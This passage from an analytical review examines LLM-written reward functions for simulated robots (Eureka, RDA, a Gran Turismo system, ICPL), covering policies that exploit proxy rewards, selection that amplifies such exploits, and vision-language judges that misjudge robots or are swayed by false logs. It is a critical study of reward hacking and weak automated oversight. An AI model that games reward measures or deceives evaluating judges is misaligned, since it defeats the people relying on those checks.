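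In DrEureka, people had to anticipate another simulator fault. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, simulator errors sometimes produced extreme readings of the cube's rotation speed. Ma and colleagues therefore asked for about 0.25 radians per second and capped the speed that $F$ counts at the same value. As an invented example, suppose a cube doesn't turn at all, but the simulator wrongly reports 2.5 radians per second on one step in ten. Its average reported speed would be 0.25 without the cap, the same as for a cube turning steadily at the requested speed, but 0.025 with it.

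### Selection by F makes the problem worse

If GPT-4 had written both running rewards in the same round, selection would have favoured the one that failed on the real robot. For this task, $F$ is the sum of $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$ over the steps of an attempt. If each policy held its average simulated speed throughout, the dragging policy would score 0.89 per step and the other 0.70. Ma and colleagues give a similar reason for adding the safety instruction. Policies can often raise the simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, which favours reward functions without safety terms.

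The size of the search matters as well. Suppose a share $q$ of candidates score higher than all the honest ones by means of an exploit, and that candidates are independent. The probability that at least one such candidate appears among $n$ is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For one round of Eureka and for a full run, this gives:

| Share of candidates with a high-scoring exploit | At least one among 16 | At least one among 80 |
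|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |
| 1% | 15% | 55% |
| 5% | 56% | 98% |

Eureka always keeps the candidate with the highest $F$, so an exploiting candidate wins whenever one appears. If 5% of candidates used an exploit that didn't affect the score, the winner of a round would have a 5% chance of using it. Because the exploit raises the score, selection alone increases that chance to 56%.

These percentages illustrate the effect and don't estimate how often it happens. Nobody has measured $q$ for Eureka, and it must vary between tasks. The candidates also aren't independent. If the 16 candidates contain only eight distinct ideas, the 56% falls to 34%. In later rounds, dependence makes an exploit more likely, because every new candidate starts from the previous winner's code and may inherit its exploit. A candidate without the exploit could also outscore those with it, especially late in the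 search.

Better training doesn't necessarily prevent these exploits. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, cites Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents exploit badly specified rewards more, sometimes with an abrupt change in behaviour. The paper also extends the idea of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, from rewards to the statistics that people use to evaluate policies. In the running example, both the reward and $F$ were proxies for a usable gait.

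### People also overfit their rewards

Choosing a reward function by its score in a single setup caused trouble before language models did the writing. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats some alternative in the setup on which the designer tested it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of setups. In symbols, $r_1$ is overfit to the setups $D_1$ if there is an $r_2$ such that

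$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M(r_1)] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M(r_2)] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M(r_1)] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[M(r_2)]$$

where $M$ is the score on the actual task and $D$ is the wider range of learning algorithms, settings and environments. An overfit reward isn't necessarily an exploit, since the agent may do exactly what the designer wanted in the original setup. But the two share a cause. The designer keeps whatever scores best, and the score doesn't show whether the success depends on an accident of the setup.

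In an extreme case from the food-and-water world, Booth and colleagues trained agents on one reward function with two standard learning algorithms, DDQN and A2C. Over 5,000 training attempts of 200 steps each, the DDQN agents avoided hunger for an average of about 46 steps per attempt, and the A2C agents for about 0.02. Another 30 training runs with each algorithm confirmed that the difference wasn't chance. Anyone who had tried only DDQN would have seen nothing wrong with the reward function.

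Booth and colleagues then looked for the same problem in the reward functions that their 30 participants had written. Each participant had tried about four functions and submitted one. The researchers retrained agents on all the functions with three standard algorithms and compared each submission with the functions its author had rejected. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had rejected a function that did clearly better with at least one algorithm. One participant's rejected function kept DDQN agents from hunger for about 28 steps per attempt, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one.

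The figure of 15 out of 22 depends on a fairly generous test. A rejected function counted as "clearly better" if it gained about four steps out of 200 with any one of the three algorithms. The researchers also disregarded the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen, so some of the submitted functions may have been good choices for their original setup. The study shows that a reward function's success often doesn't carry over to other algorithms and settings, but it doesn't show that these participants chose badly.

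Eureka's search has the same weakness on a larger scale, since it compares up to 80 candidates in a run and Booth and colleagues' participants compared about four. Ma and colleagues trained the final policies for each task with one learning algorithm and one group of settings, which the benchmark's designers had tuned for the human-written rewards. Eureka's published scores therefore can't show how well its reward functions would work with another algorithm.

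## Adding a model that watches the robot

A thrown package and a pushed one can produce the same training statistics but look different on video. A vision-language model (VLM) that watches the robot and writes the feedback can address this. *Task Success is not Enough* (2024) had already examined video-language models as critics of undesirable behaviour. Lee and colleagues built such a critic into a Eureka-style loop, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), and compared it with numerical feedback, using OpenAI's GPT-5, the same task instructions and the same computing budget for both. Another VLM rated RDA's robots as better at following their instructions, but the reliance on its ratings is the weak point of the experiment.

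### Splitting the task and filming the result

RDA first has GPT-5 split the written instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one. The published list for a humanoid delivering a package has seven subtasks: stand upright, walk round behind the box, place both hands on its rear face, line up with the destination, push steadily, move the box smoothly towards the target, and stop it within 10 centimetres. GPT-5 then writes several reward functions with components for these subtasks.

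RDA trains a policy on each candidate reward function and films three attempts. GPT-5 goes through the subtasks in order, describes what the robot does in each, scores it 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score. RDA averages the scores over subtasks and attempts and selects the candidate with the highest average. GPT-5 can then reword one subtask before it revises that candidate's code. Lee and colleagues ran five rounds, with four candidates per round for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoid tasks. A full search for one humanoid task took 240 to 360 hours on a graphics processor.

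According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier system for the racing game Gran Turismo used a VLM to filter out unsafe candidates, but didn't use the VLM's output to suggest revisions to the code. RDA's explanations are meant to provide those suggestions.

The critic receives only a sample of the robot's behaviour. Each query includes 20 images, and a humanoid attempt can last 500 steps, so evenly spaced images would be about 25 steps apart. A brief collision could fall between two of them. If a fault occurs in one attempt in ten, there is also a 73% chance that none of the three filmed attempts will include it.

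Along with the images, the critic, GPT-5, receives the reward code and the value of every reward component at individual steps. It is prompted to describe the behaviour from the images and then "classify success using reward values". RDA's feedback therefore includes images and a record of single attempts, both of which Eureka's lacks. The record is much like the trajectory feedback in CARD.

### RDA and Eureka on 16 tasks

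The experiment covered 12 tabletop robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Lee and colleagues report a success rate, measured by each benchmark's own test, and an alignment rate, based on ratings of videos of the final policies by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

| Task | Alignment: RDA | Alignment: Eureka | Success: RDA | Success: Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
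| ManiSkill, mean of 12 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| HumanoidBench, mean of 4 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Push a box | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and leave | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball layup | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The two systems performed similarly on the tabletop tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude that coarse reward statistics are enough for tasks this short. A second measure may also add little because the instructions are so simple. In the charger task, for example, the robot only has to pick up a charger and plug it in, so it has few ways to succeed without following the instruction. Only RDA ever completed this task, but Eureka did better on both measures when inserting a peg, with 0.99 success to RDA's 0.67.

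Eureka's result on one tabletop task, lifting a peg upright, does resemble the exploits that statistics miss. Both systems' policies succeeded every time, but Eureka's had an alignment rate of only 0.46, compared with 1.00 for RDA's.

The gap in alignment is much larger on HumanoidBench, where the instructions describe how the robot should move as well as what it should achieve. Lee and colleagues wrote these instructions because HumanoidBench has none of its own. RDA's success rate there was ten points lower than Eureka's, partly because rewards for early subtasks can interfere with later ones. In the basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

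The version of Eureka in this comparison also differs somewhat from the original. It wrote four or eight candidates per round instead of 16, its prompt asked for one modification at a time, and it lacked the three rules for reading the log that Ma and colleagues had given GPT-4. The comparison is fair in that both systems worked under the same limits, but it doesn't show how RDA would perform against the original Eureka.

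### From a thrown box to a pushed one

The package task shows most clearly why it helps to watch the robot. In the simulator code that Lee and colleagues publish, a delivery counts and the attempt ends once the box is within 10 centimetres of the target horizontally. Height doesn't matter, so a box in mid-air above the target counts. The box is an 80-centimetre cube that weighs only about 2.6 kilograms. Eureka's humanoid threw or kicked it to the target and succeeded 95% of the time, with an alignment rate of 0.29.

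RDA's first successful policies, which leaned on the box, scored no better on alignment, at 0.30, but later rounds raised the score to 0.68. Lee and colleagues report the timing inconsistently: their text puts full success after the second round and the 0.68 at the fourth, while a figure caption gives the first and the fifth. In both versions, alignment kept rising after success had reached its maximum, so ranking candidates by success alone would not have favored the later policies.

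They describe one round with a leaning humanoid in detail. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5 and concluded that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for using the hands. It then changed the subtask to require both palms flat on the rear face in continuous contact, and rewrote the code to match.

The new code gives each hand a contact score

$$c = e^{-5d} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{10p}}$$

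where $d$ is the hand's distance in metres from the centre of the rear face, and $p$ is its position along the direction of the push, measured from the middle of the box and negative behind it. The code multiplies the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two scores:

$$r_{\text{forward}} = (1 - e^{-v}) \cdot \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

Here $v$ is the box's speed towards the target, or 0 if it is moving away. The reward for getting closer to the target has the same multiplier. One well-placed hand is no longer enough, and the robot stops getting reward for a throw as soon as the box leaves its hands. Once the rear face is a metre away, the multiplier is below 0.01.

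Lee and colleagues describe this as requiring both hands to be in contact with the box, but the code measures only how near they are. A hand hovering 5 centimetres behind the centre of the face scores 0.77, while a palm pressed against the face 30 centimetres to one side scores only 0.22. The humanoid could still push with its torso if it kept both hands near the middle. GPT-5 could hardly have measured contact directly, because its prompt allowed only the simulator's existing readings and the published list has no contact sensor.

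The published attempt also shows a failure rather than success by the wrong method. The box stopped just outside the target, and the humanoid stayed pressed against it until time ran out. Reward flooding is a possible cause. The initial reward function printed for this task gives up to 1.10 per step for everything except success, and 8 once for success, which ends the attempt. With the discount factor of 0.98, a robot that received half the per-step maximum would collect more than the success bonus in fewer than 20 further steps. This policy must have trained on a different function, since the analysis quotes hand-contact values of up to 0.53 and the printed code caps them at 0.15. If that function had similar weights, reward flooding was the more urgent fault, and GPT-5 didn't mention it.

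### Better feedback or a better choice of candidate

To find out which part of RDA mattered, Lee and colleagues added its parts to Eureka one at a time. These are averages over the charger and package tasks, with three random seeds each:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Training continues from the previous round's best checkpoint | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Trajectory analysis added | 0.82 | 0.83 |
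| Subtasks added (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The increase from 0.35 to 0.82 is by far the largest, and Lee and colleagues conclude that visual feedback is the critical mechanism. The last increase, in success rate from 0.83 to 1.00, is much weaker evidence that subtasks help, because one failed run out of six would account for it.

The large jump may come from both better critiques and better selection of candidates, since, unlike Eureka, full RDA doesn't rank them by success. Lee and colleagues don't say which ranking the version with trajectory analysis used.

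The choice of ranking could change the winner of a round. The published leaning attempt scored 1 on two subtasks and 0.5 on the other five, an average of 0.64, but it failed the task. Suppose another candidate throws the box onto the target every time, and GPT-5 scores it 1 on four subtasks and 0 on the three that involve the hands and steady pushing, an average of 0.57. Eureka would carry the throwing candidate forward because it has a success score of 1, compared with 0 for the leaning attempt. RDA would carry the leaning attempt forward because of its higher average, so the next round would start from a reward function that at least keeps the robot behind the box. This would happen even if the language model never received the critique.

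A second experiment hints at how much RDA depends on choosing among candidates rather than on the critique. Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates per round on the same two tasks. With eight, RDA reached an alignment rate of 0.84 and a success rate of 1.00. With one, the rates were 0.46 and 0.20. A single candidate leaves nothing to choose from within a round, so improvement had to come almost entirely from the critique. But more candidates also make it more likely that at least one is good, whatever method ranks them, and there is no matching result for Eureka with one candidate. The experiment therefore shows that RDA needs a pool of candidates, but not how much of the benefit comes from choosing among them by video.

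The images may not have been essential to the critique either. In the published charger example, the arm carried the charger to the socket and then hovered in front of it. GPT-5's critique was that the position reward had levelled off at about 0.72 while the success bonus stayed at zero, which left little incentive to push. All of that is in the step-by-step numbers. The revised code adds a reward that grows steeply over the last centimetre. Lee and colleagues don't report a version of RDA that uses the numbers from single attempts without images, which would show what the images add.

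The prompts also differ. Both systems instruct GPT-5 to write rewards that maximise task success, but only RDA also instructs it to look for unnatural or unintended behaviour, such as crawling, and to reword subtasks to discourage it. In DrEureka, adding a few sentences to the task description was enough to turn a hip-dragging gait into a usable one, without any video. Some of RDA's advantage could therefore come from asking for natural movement.

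### GPT-4.1 as the judge

GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each final policy, four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5. With three seeds, this gave 60 ratings per task. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over GPT-5 because GPT-5 had guided the search and they didn't want it to grade the result too. That is a sensible precaution, but the two models could still make the same mistakes. Those mistakes would favour RDA, because it selects policies that look right to a VLM and Eureka doesn't.

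Lee and colleagues report no comparison between these ratings and human ones. Their results give two reasons to want one, the more serious being the basketball task, where RDA's policies have a perfect alignment rate. Under the rating instructions, a video gets a 5 only if all actions and goals were performed as intended, and even a 4 requires the goal to be achieved. But the benchmark recorded no successes, and Lee and colleagues observed that the robot was not learning to throw the ball at the basket. GPT-4.1 seems to have given top marks to layups in which the robot never shot the ball.

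Basketball accounts for more than half of RDA's advantage over Eureka on HumanoidBench. If RDA's basketball policies had received the same 0.50 as Eureka's, RDA's average would fall from 0.70 to 0.58.

The charger task has a milder version of the same problem. RDA's alignment rate is again 1.00, although a third of its attempts failed. Success requires the charger to be within 5 millimetres of its final position, which is hard to judge from a video frame.

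It is also unclear how the ratings became percentages. The stated method is to divide by 5, which can't give less than 0.2, yet many published values are lower and some are 0. Presumably a rating of 1 counted as 0 and a rating of 5 as 1. The average of 60 such ratings could be any multiple of 1/240, but all 64 published values (four methods on 16 tasks) are multiples of 1/24, to within rounding. Taking the median of each seed's 20 ratings before averaging would produce that pattern. If so, the published values are coarser than averages of all 60 ratings would be.

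This casts little doubt on the package result, because a thrown box is easy to recognise and the published images and code fit the ratings. The average over four tasks deserves less confidence.

### How often VLMs misjudge a robot

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared the verdicts of 13 VLMs with the known outcomes of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. GPT-4o scored 0.69. *FailBench* did not test GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, so the results indicate how accurate VLMs generally are, not RDA's own error rate.

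The type of evidence mattered more than the type of robot. Models were close to perfect when the outcome depended on which object had visibly moved, but close to chance when it depended on whether two things had touched. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, none exceeded 0.60. So a VLM should reliably notice that a package has flown through the air, but will probably do badly at judging whether both palms are pressing on it. Navasardyan and colleagues also found that unclear evidence made the models more likely to report success, and that more reasoning didn't fix this.

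The closest test of RDA's critic comes from *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a system that generates video predictions of robot actions. *OSCAR* compared the same release of GPT-5 with human labels on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. GPT-5 agreed with the label on 78 clips. It recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes, so it mistook successes for failures more often than the reverse, which is the opposite of the bias in FailBench. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model, the prompt or the videos, so a designer can't assume it in advance.

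Even a 10% rate of false passes matters when the judge's scores decide which candidate wins. If all eight candidates in a round are bad and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 57%. RDA reduces this risk by scoring three attempts per candidate in several parts, though this helps less if the judge makes the same mistake each time it sees a given behaviour.

Wording is another source of error. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a test in which GPT-5.1 scored the same robot recordings under different phrasings of the instruction. Among 613 recordings whose instructions varied in vocabulary, 15.3% received a failing score under one phrasing and a passing score under another. The share was 30.0% among 834 recordings whose instructions switched between describing the action and describing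 the goal. This matters for RDA, which rewords its own subtasks between rounds. "Both palms flat" is a stricter demand than "both hands on the rear face", so identical behaviour could score lower in a later round. At the end, RDA returns the best reward function from all rounds. If it compares the raw averages, the looser wording gives earlier candidates an advantage.

The numbers beside the images could mislead the critic too. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) showed three VLMs clips of a robot losing ground, along with a false log line claiming progress. Correct verdicts flipped 10 to 35 percentage points more often than with a neutral line. Warning the VLMs that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. The study tested sentences rather than reward values, but RDA's critic reads a component named "hand contact" that is high whenever the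 hands are close, even if they aren't touching. The critic's prompt tells it to rely on these values and doesn't warn that they might be wrong.

### A second judge written as code

Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy*, released in 2026, pairs a VLM with a program that tests whether the robot has done the task. A user types a request such as "do a backflip", and a language model writes both the test program and a reward function. The system trains with several seeds and settings. The program and the VLM then each evaluate the policy, and another component combines their results. If the policy fails, a language model diagnoses the problem, rewrites the reward function and adjusts the training settings.

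A program can read exact heights, speeds and angles that a VLM can only estimate from images, but the VLM can notice a strange posture that the program doesn't measure. An exploit would have to get past both judges, unless the system lets one overrule the other too easily. Both could still miss contact force if the program doesn't check it. Krafton AI describes the design but gives no results, so whether it improves on a VLM alone remains untested.

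## Written human comments in the loop

RDA has a vision-language model (VLM) watch the robot and write the critique. In one of their 2023 Eureka experiments, Ma and colleagues gave that job to a person and suggested VLMs as a possible replacement. A person knows what good behaviour should look like and can describe faults that no reward component measures. The main questions are how much the comments improve the policy and whether a model could have written them just as well.

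### Four comments on a running humanoid

The task was the humanoid that should run as fast as possible. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round, and a person's comment replaced the training statistics. A single candidate leaves nothing to rank, so $F$ played no part in selection or critique. The published exchange consists of five reward functions and four comments, paraphrased here:

| Round | Change to the reward function | Comment on the result |
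|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards forward speed; penalises energy use, joints at their limits and tipping over | This looks like a forward squat jump; make it look like running |
| 2 | Adds rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground | This looks like a duck walk: the legs alternate, but the torso is very low |
| 3 | Doubles the reward for an upright torso; adds a reward for height and a penalty for a torso below 1 metre | The robot is hopping on one foot |
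| 4 | Adds penalties for unequal leg use and fast rotation; drops both height terms | The penalty for a low torso has gone; put it back |
| 5 | Restores that penalty | None |

Some of the new code doesn't measure what GPT-4 labeled it as measuring. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses entries 54 and 55 of the robot's observations, but according to the published simulator code, those entries are joint forces, and the force sensor readings start at entry 75. The code also sums the count over all the simulated robots, so every robot gets the same penalty regardless of its own feet.

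The reward for alternating legs is the absolute difference between the first two joint angles. Ma and colleagues list the joints of a similar humanoid for another simulator, and the first two are both in the waist. If the order is the same here, the term rewards a twisted waist. Even if the angles belong to the legs, the robot can earn the reward by holding its legs apart without alternating them.

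The next policy did alternate its legs, perhaps because of the other changes or by chance. The person could judge the gait from the video without knowing whether the code was right, and could comment again if the gait looked wrong. In this experiment, human comments replaced ordinary Eureka's selection by $F$ as the way to catch bad edits.

Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that writing them wouldn't require expertise. The first three didn't require any, but the fourth is about the code, and its writer must have noticed that GPT-4 had deleted a term between rounds. Someone who only watched the videos might have seen the torso drop again, but would have needed another round to find out whether GPT-4 could fix it.

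### Fifteen votes to five

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of this runner and one of the best runner from ordinary Eureka. The students had not worked on the research, and their familiarity with reinforcement learning varied widely. Fifteen preferred the runner trained with comments, and five preferred the other. The preferred runner was 26% slower, at 5.58 compared with 7.53. Since $F$ for this task is forward speed, the comments improved the gait but lowered $F$, and a system that selected by $F$ would have rejected the runner that most students preferred.

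If viewers had no preference, a vote at least this lopsided would happen about 4% of the time. The 95% interval for the share who prefer the runner developed with human comments is wide, from 51% to 91%. It accounts only for variation in which viewers were sampled, because all 20 compared the same two policies. Different comments, or different GPT-4 code written from the same comments, could have produced a worse runner.

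The experiment covers one task and one exchange of comments. It has no control to show what the comments contributed, such as five rounds of one candidate each with statistics in place of comments. The two runners' reward functions were selected differently as well as critiqued differently, since ordinary Eureka picked the one that produced the fastest runner from up to 400 candidates. Selecting so strongly for speed could produce an odd gait, so some of the improvement may have come from no longer doing that.

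There is also no control with a better task description. The comments repeatedly asked for upright running, which the person could have requested before the first round, much as DrEureka included a safety instruction in its prompt. But nobody would have thought to rule out a duck walk or one-legged hopping in advance, which is the best argument for commenting after seeing the result.

The final code gives a reward of −1 on any step with fast rotation, however fast the robot is running. This probably made the gait steadier and may explain some of the lost speed. Ma and colleagues describe the gait as safer and more stable, but the vote measured only which video people preferred.

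### Starting from a reward function written by a person

Eureka can also use human input before training starts. Ma and colleagues replaced the output of Eureka's first round with the benchmark's human-written reward function, after removing unused variables and listing its components separately. The rest of the loop was unchanged, still using training statistics as the critique and $F$ for selection. They tried this on several of the tasks with two robot hands, including some where the human-written reward was much worse than Eureka's own. The result beat both the human-written reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried.

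They suggest this is because designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. The earlier kettle example fits this explanation, because GPT-4 kept all three of the person's components and mainly changed their form and scale.

This is useful to someone who already has a mediocre reward function, but the person contributes code and never comments on the robot's resulting behaviour. The reported improvement is only in $F$.

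### A VLM chooses the car and a person comments on it

A later system, described in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), combines human comments with a wider search to train cars for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. (The first author is not the Ma of Eureka.) The paper compares the system with GT Sophy, a racing agent that had beaten top human players and whose reward function experts had refined over a long period.

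The written goal was to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport. It was deliberately vague, and the system had no $F$. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, a filter discarded five, and the system trained a policy on each of the other five.

GPT-4.1 then compared the five policies in all ten possible pairs. It received video of up to three minutes of racing, cut into 15-second clips, along with numerical data for each frame. It described matching clips from two cars side by side, and a language model read all the descriptions and picked the better car, with no ties allowed.

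To turn these choices into a ranking, the system fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy $i$ a score $b_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i} + e^{b_j}}$$

The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed choices most likely. When every pair of policies is compared exactly once, as here, the scores rank the policies in the same order as counting each one's wins across its four comparisons. The model would matter more if some pairs were missing.

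The VLM selects the policy with the highest score, and a person then watches it and writes a comment. This way, the person watches one policy per round instead of five. The next prompt contains the comment, the policy's reward code and the value of each reward component over training.

### Filtering reward functions before training

The filter uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced to measure how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. The person says which of two recorded attempts is better, and the reward function also ranks them, by the return each would earn. If the two rankings agree on $P$ pairs and disagree on $Q$, then without ties the coefficient is

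$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Calculating it requires no training and no known correct reward.

Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather leave the car parked than accept one crash in ten drives, but otherwise agrees with the ranking. The safe drive, the parked car, the crash and the policy make six pairs, and the reward function orders five of them as the person does, so $\sigma$ is 0.67. Changing the crash reward to −100 lowers the policy's expected return to −1 and raises $\sigma$ to 1.

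In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for the food-and-water world. Seeing the coefficient alongside the reward functions, rather than the functions alone, raised their rate of choosing functions that trained good policies by 41%, and 82% of them preferred having it. The study was small, but the participants were doing almost the same job as the filter.

The Gran Turismo system instead compares average reward per step, as CARD's check does, and takes its preferences from the VLM's earlier choices. A high coefficient therefore means agreement with the VLM, not with a person.

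The filter probably did little in the main experiment, as Ma, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge. They found that it predicted the VLM's choices clearly better than chance only with about 100 stored preferences. Each round added ten, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 in the last. Selection and comments are therefore the more plausible causes of the results.

### Results with and without the comments

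The researchers ran three versions ten times each. One researcher wrote all the human comments. In the version without them, a language model replaced the comment with a summary of the winning policy's behaviour, written from the VLM's clip descriptions. The version with one candidate per round reproduces the interactive form of Text2Reward.

| | Five trained per round, human comments | One trained per round, human comments | Five trained per round, machine summaries |
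|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within the limits for collisions and leaving the track | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Runs that finished higher than GT Sophy on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best policy's average distance from the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

The limits in the top row were the longest collision time and the longest time off the track among five trained copies of GT Sophy. For comparison, GT Sophy's distance from the leader was 318 metres and an expert human player's was 549 metres.

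The left and right columns differ only in who wrote the critique, so this is a much cleaner test than Eureka's humanoid test. The difference between ten valid runs and three is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.003). Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also report that the reward functions' performance tended to diverge over the rounds when no person commented.

Three runs against one is too few to tell whether the human comments affected how often a policy beat GT Sophy. The comments seem to have been most useful for keeping the cars within the rules. A person comments in both the left and middle columns, so comparing them shows the effect of searching more widely, which is also too small to be sure of.

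In the right-hand column, the reward-writing model still received a description of the car's behaviour, so the column does not test statistics alone. The instructions for that description may have weakened it by telling the language model to be objective and not to say whether any behaviour was good or bad, whereas the person was free to point out a fault and ask for a correction. The person was also one of the researchers and may have known that collisions and leaving the track would decide whether a run counted.

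The VLM was much better at choosing between cars. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of policies, and the VLM agreed with them 74% of the time, close to the 79% for their agreement with each other. With only video, which was all the people had, the VLM's agreement fell to 63%. These choices were based on the same clip descriptions as the machine summaries, so the descriptions contained enough information to choose the better policy.

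One explanation is that the summaries didn't include a judgement about what to fix. Another is that the descriptions were accurate enough to compare two cars but not to describe one on its own. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues showed the clips in pairs because errors matter less when the task is only to pick the car that did better.

When asked, the system also produced cars that race in reverse and cars that drift as much as possible. Each took one run, with the behaviour judged by eye. Nobody had a reward function ready for these tasks, so the results show that the method can do more than copy GT Sophy, though there is no version without human comments for comparison.

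### A person in the VLM's place

In *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos*, Mahesheka, Xie and colleagues (2024) found no such advantage for the person. They trained simulated robots to copy movements from online videos of animals and people. The five movements were a spider walking, a spider jumping, a person running, a person landing in a split, and a dog hopping. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the original video with one of the robot and described the problems. GPT-4o then used this critique and the values of the reward components to revise the reward code.

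In a version called "Human as VLM", a person wrote the critique and GPT-4o still wrote the code. This version and the VLM version each ran for up to five rounds, and the results are averages over five runs. Mahesheka and colleagues judged the robots with a score that an expert had tuned for each movement, and had ten people rate how closely each robot matched the original video. They describe the two versions as comparable.

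This result supports using a VLM for this kind of critique without contradicting the racing experiment. The critic had an example of the right behaviour to compare with the robot, so it could describe differences without deciding what good movement looks like. The videos lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, while a race lasts at least ten minutes. Gemini also had to list problems and suggest which components to rewrite, remove or add, whereas the racing summaries had to stay neutral. A VLM may therefore match a person when it has a reference video and is told to criticise, although no experiment has varied these conditions separately.

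Mahesheka and colleagues also compared their system with Eureka. Eureka did worse than the version with a VLM critic, even when it used the expert's tuned score as $F$ and the results were evaluated with that same score. This suggests that a description of the behaviour is still useful when $F is good. But Eureka had no access to the original videos, so it may have done worse because it had less information about the movement, regardless of the form of its feedback.

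The comparison with Eureka's ordinary $F$ is less informative. For the split landing, the published $F$ adds up how far the hips are from 90 degrees and how far the knees are bent, so a higher value means a worse split. If the experiments used this formula, and the published version isn't just missing a minus sign, Eureka was selecting for worse splits.

### What the comments add and how long they take

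A human comment can distinguish two policies with identical statistics whenever the person can see the difference. More detailed statistics could also distinguish some of these policies. Logging torso height, for example, would have shown that the duck-walking humanoid's torso was low, but not that this was a fault, because the task description mentioned only speed. Someone has to state that preference, either in the task description or afterwards.

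Comments can't fully replace the statistics, because a video doesn't show quantities such as contact force. The racing system and Mahesheka and colleagues' system both give the reward-writing model the component values along with the written critique, which helps it set the weights.

Watching a policy can take much longer than writing a comment on it. The four comments on the humanoid total fewer than 100 words, while a full evaluation video in the racing experiment lasts 10 to 30 minutes. At most three comments per racing run could affect the outcome, because no round follows the fourth. A person who watched each chosen race in full would spend 30 to 90 minutes. Commenting on all five policies in each of those three rounds would take 2.5 to 7.5 hours, and an ordinary Eureka run has up to 80 policies.

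The person also has to be available when each round of the search ends. GT Sophy's full training takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen game consoles. Each round uses a fifth as much training per policy, or about two days at the same speed. Commenting takes only a few minutes, but the next round can't start until the comment arrives, and an unhelpful comment can waste another two days of training.

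## Human choices between videos in the loop

People who can't explain what is wrong with a gait can often still pick the better of two. In the Gran Turismo system that Ma, Subramanian and colleagues built, a VLM made such choices and a person only commented on the winner. In two other systems, people make the choices. One of these systems, In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL), uses no other human feedback, so the reward-writing model has to infer why the person preferred one robot to another.

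### The best and the worst of six

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of five rounds. In each round, the language model writes six reward functions, replacing any that crash, and the system trains a policy on each and films the result. A person picks the best and worst videos. The next prompt contains the code and component values of the two corresponding reward functions, labeled as the good and bad examples, with an instruction to build on the good one. It also contains the component values of the earlier winning reward functions, which Yu and colleagues call the reward trace, and a second language model's description of what changed from each winner to the next.

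$F$ does not appear in the prompt. The advice on reading the log is the same as Eureka's, but omits the rule about a success rate near zero because the log has no success rate.

Choosing the best and worst of six videos gives the model little information. There are 30 possible choices, so each round conveys at most about 4.9 bits ($\log_2 30$). The choice also doesn't identify the fault, as a comment such as "the robot is hopping on one foot" would, so the model has to infer it from two programs that may differ in many ways.

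Yu and colleagues measure the person's effort in pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of $K$ videos takes $K-1$ comparisons, because each one eliminates a video. Finding the worst of the rest takes another $K-2$. After $N$ rounds, the person also picks the best of the $N$ winners, which takes $N-1$. The total is

$$Q = N(2K-3) + (N-1) = (K-1)\times 2N - 1$$

With six videos per round and five rounds, a person makes 45 comparisons during the rounds and 4 at the end, 49 in total. The four comparisons used to find the worst video in the last round are unnecessary, because no later prompt uses that video.

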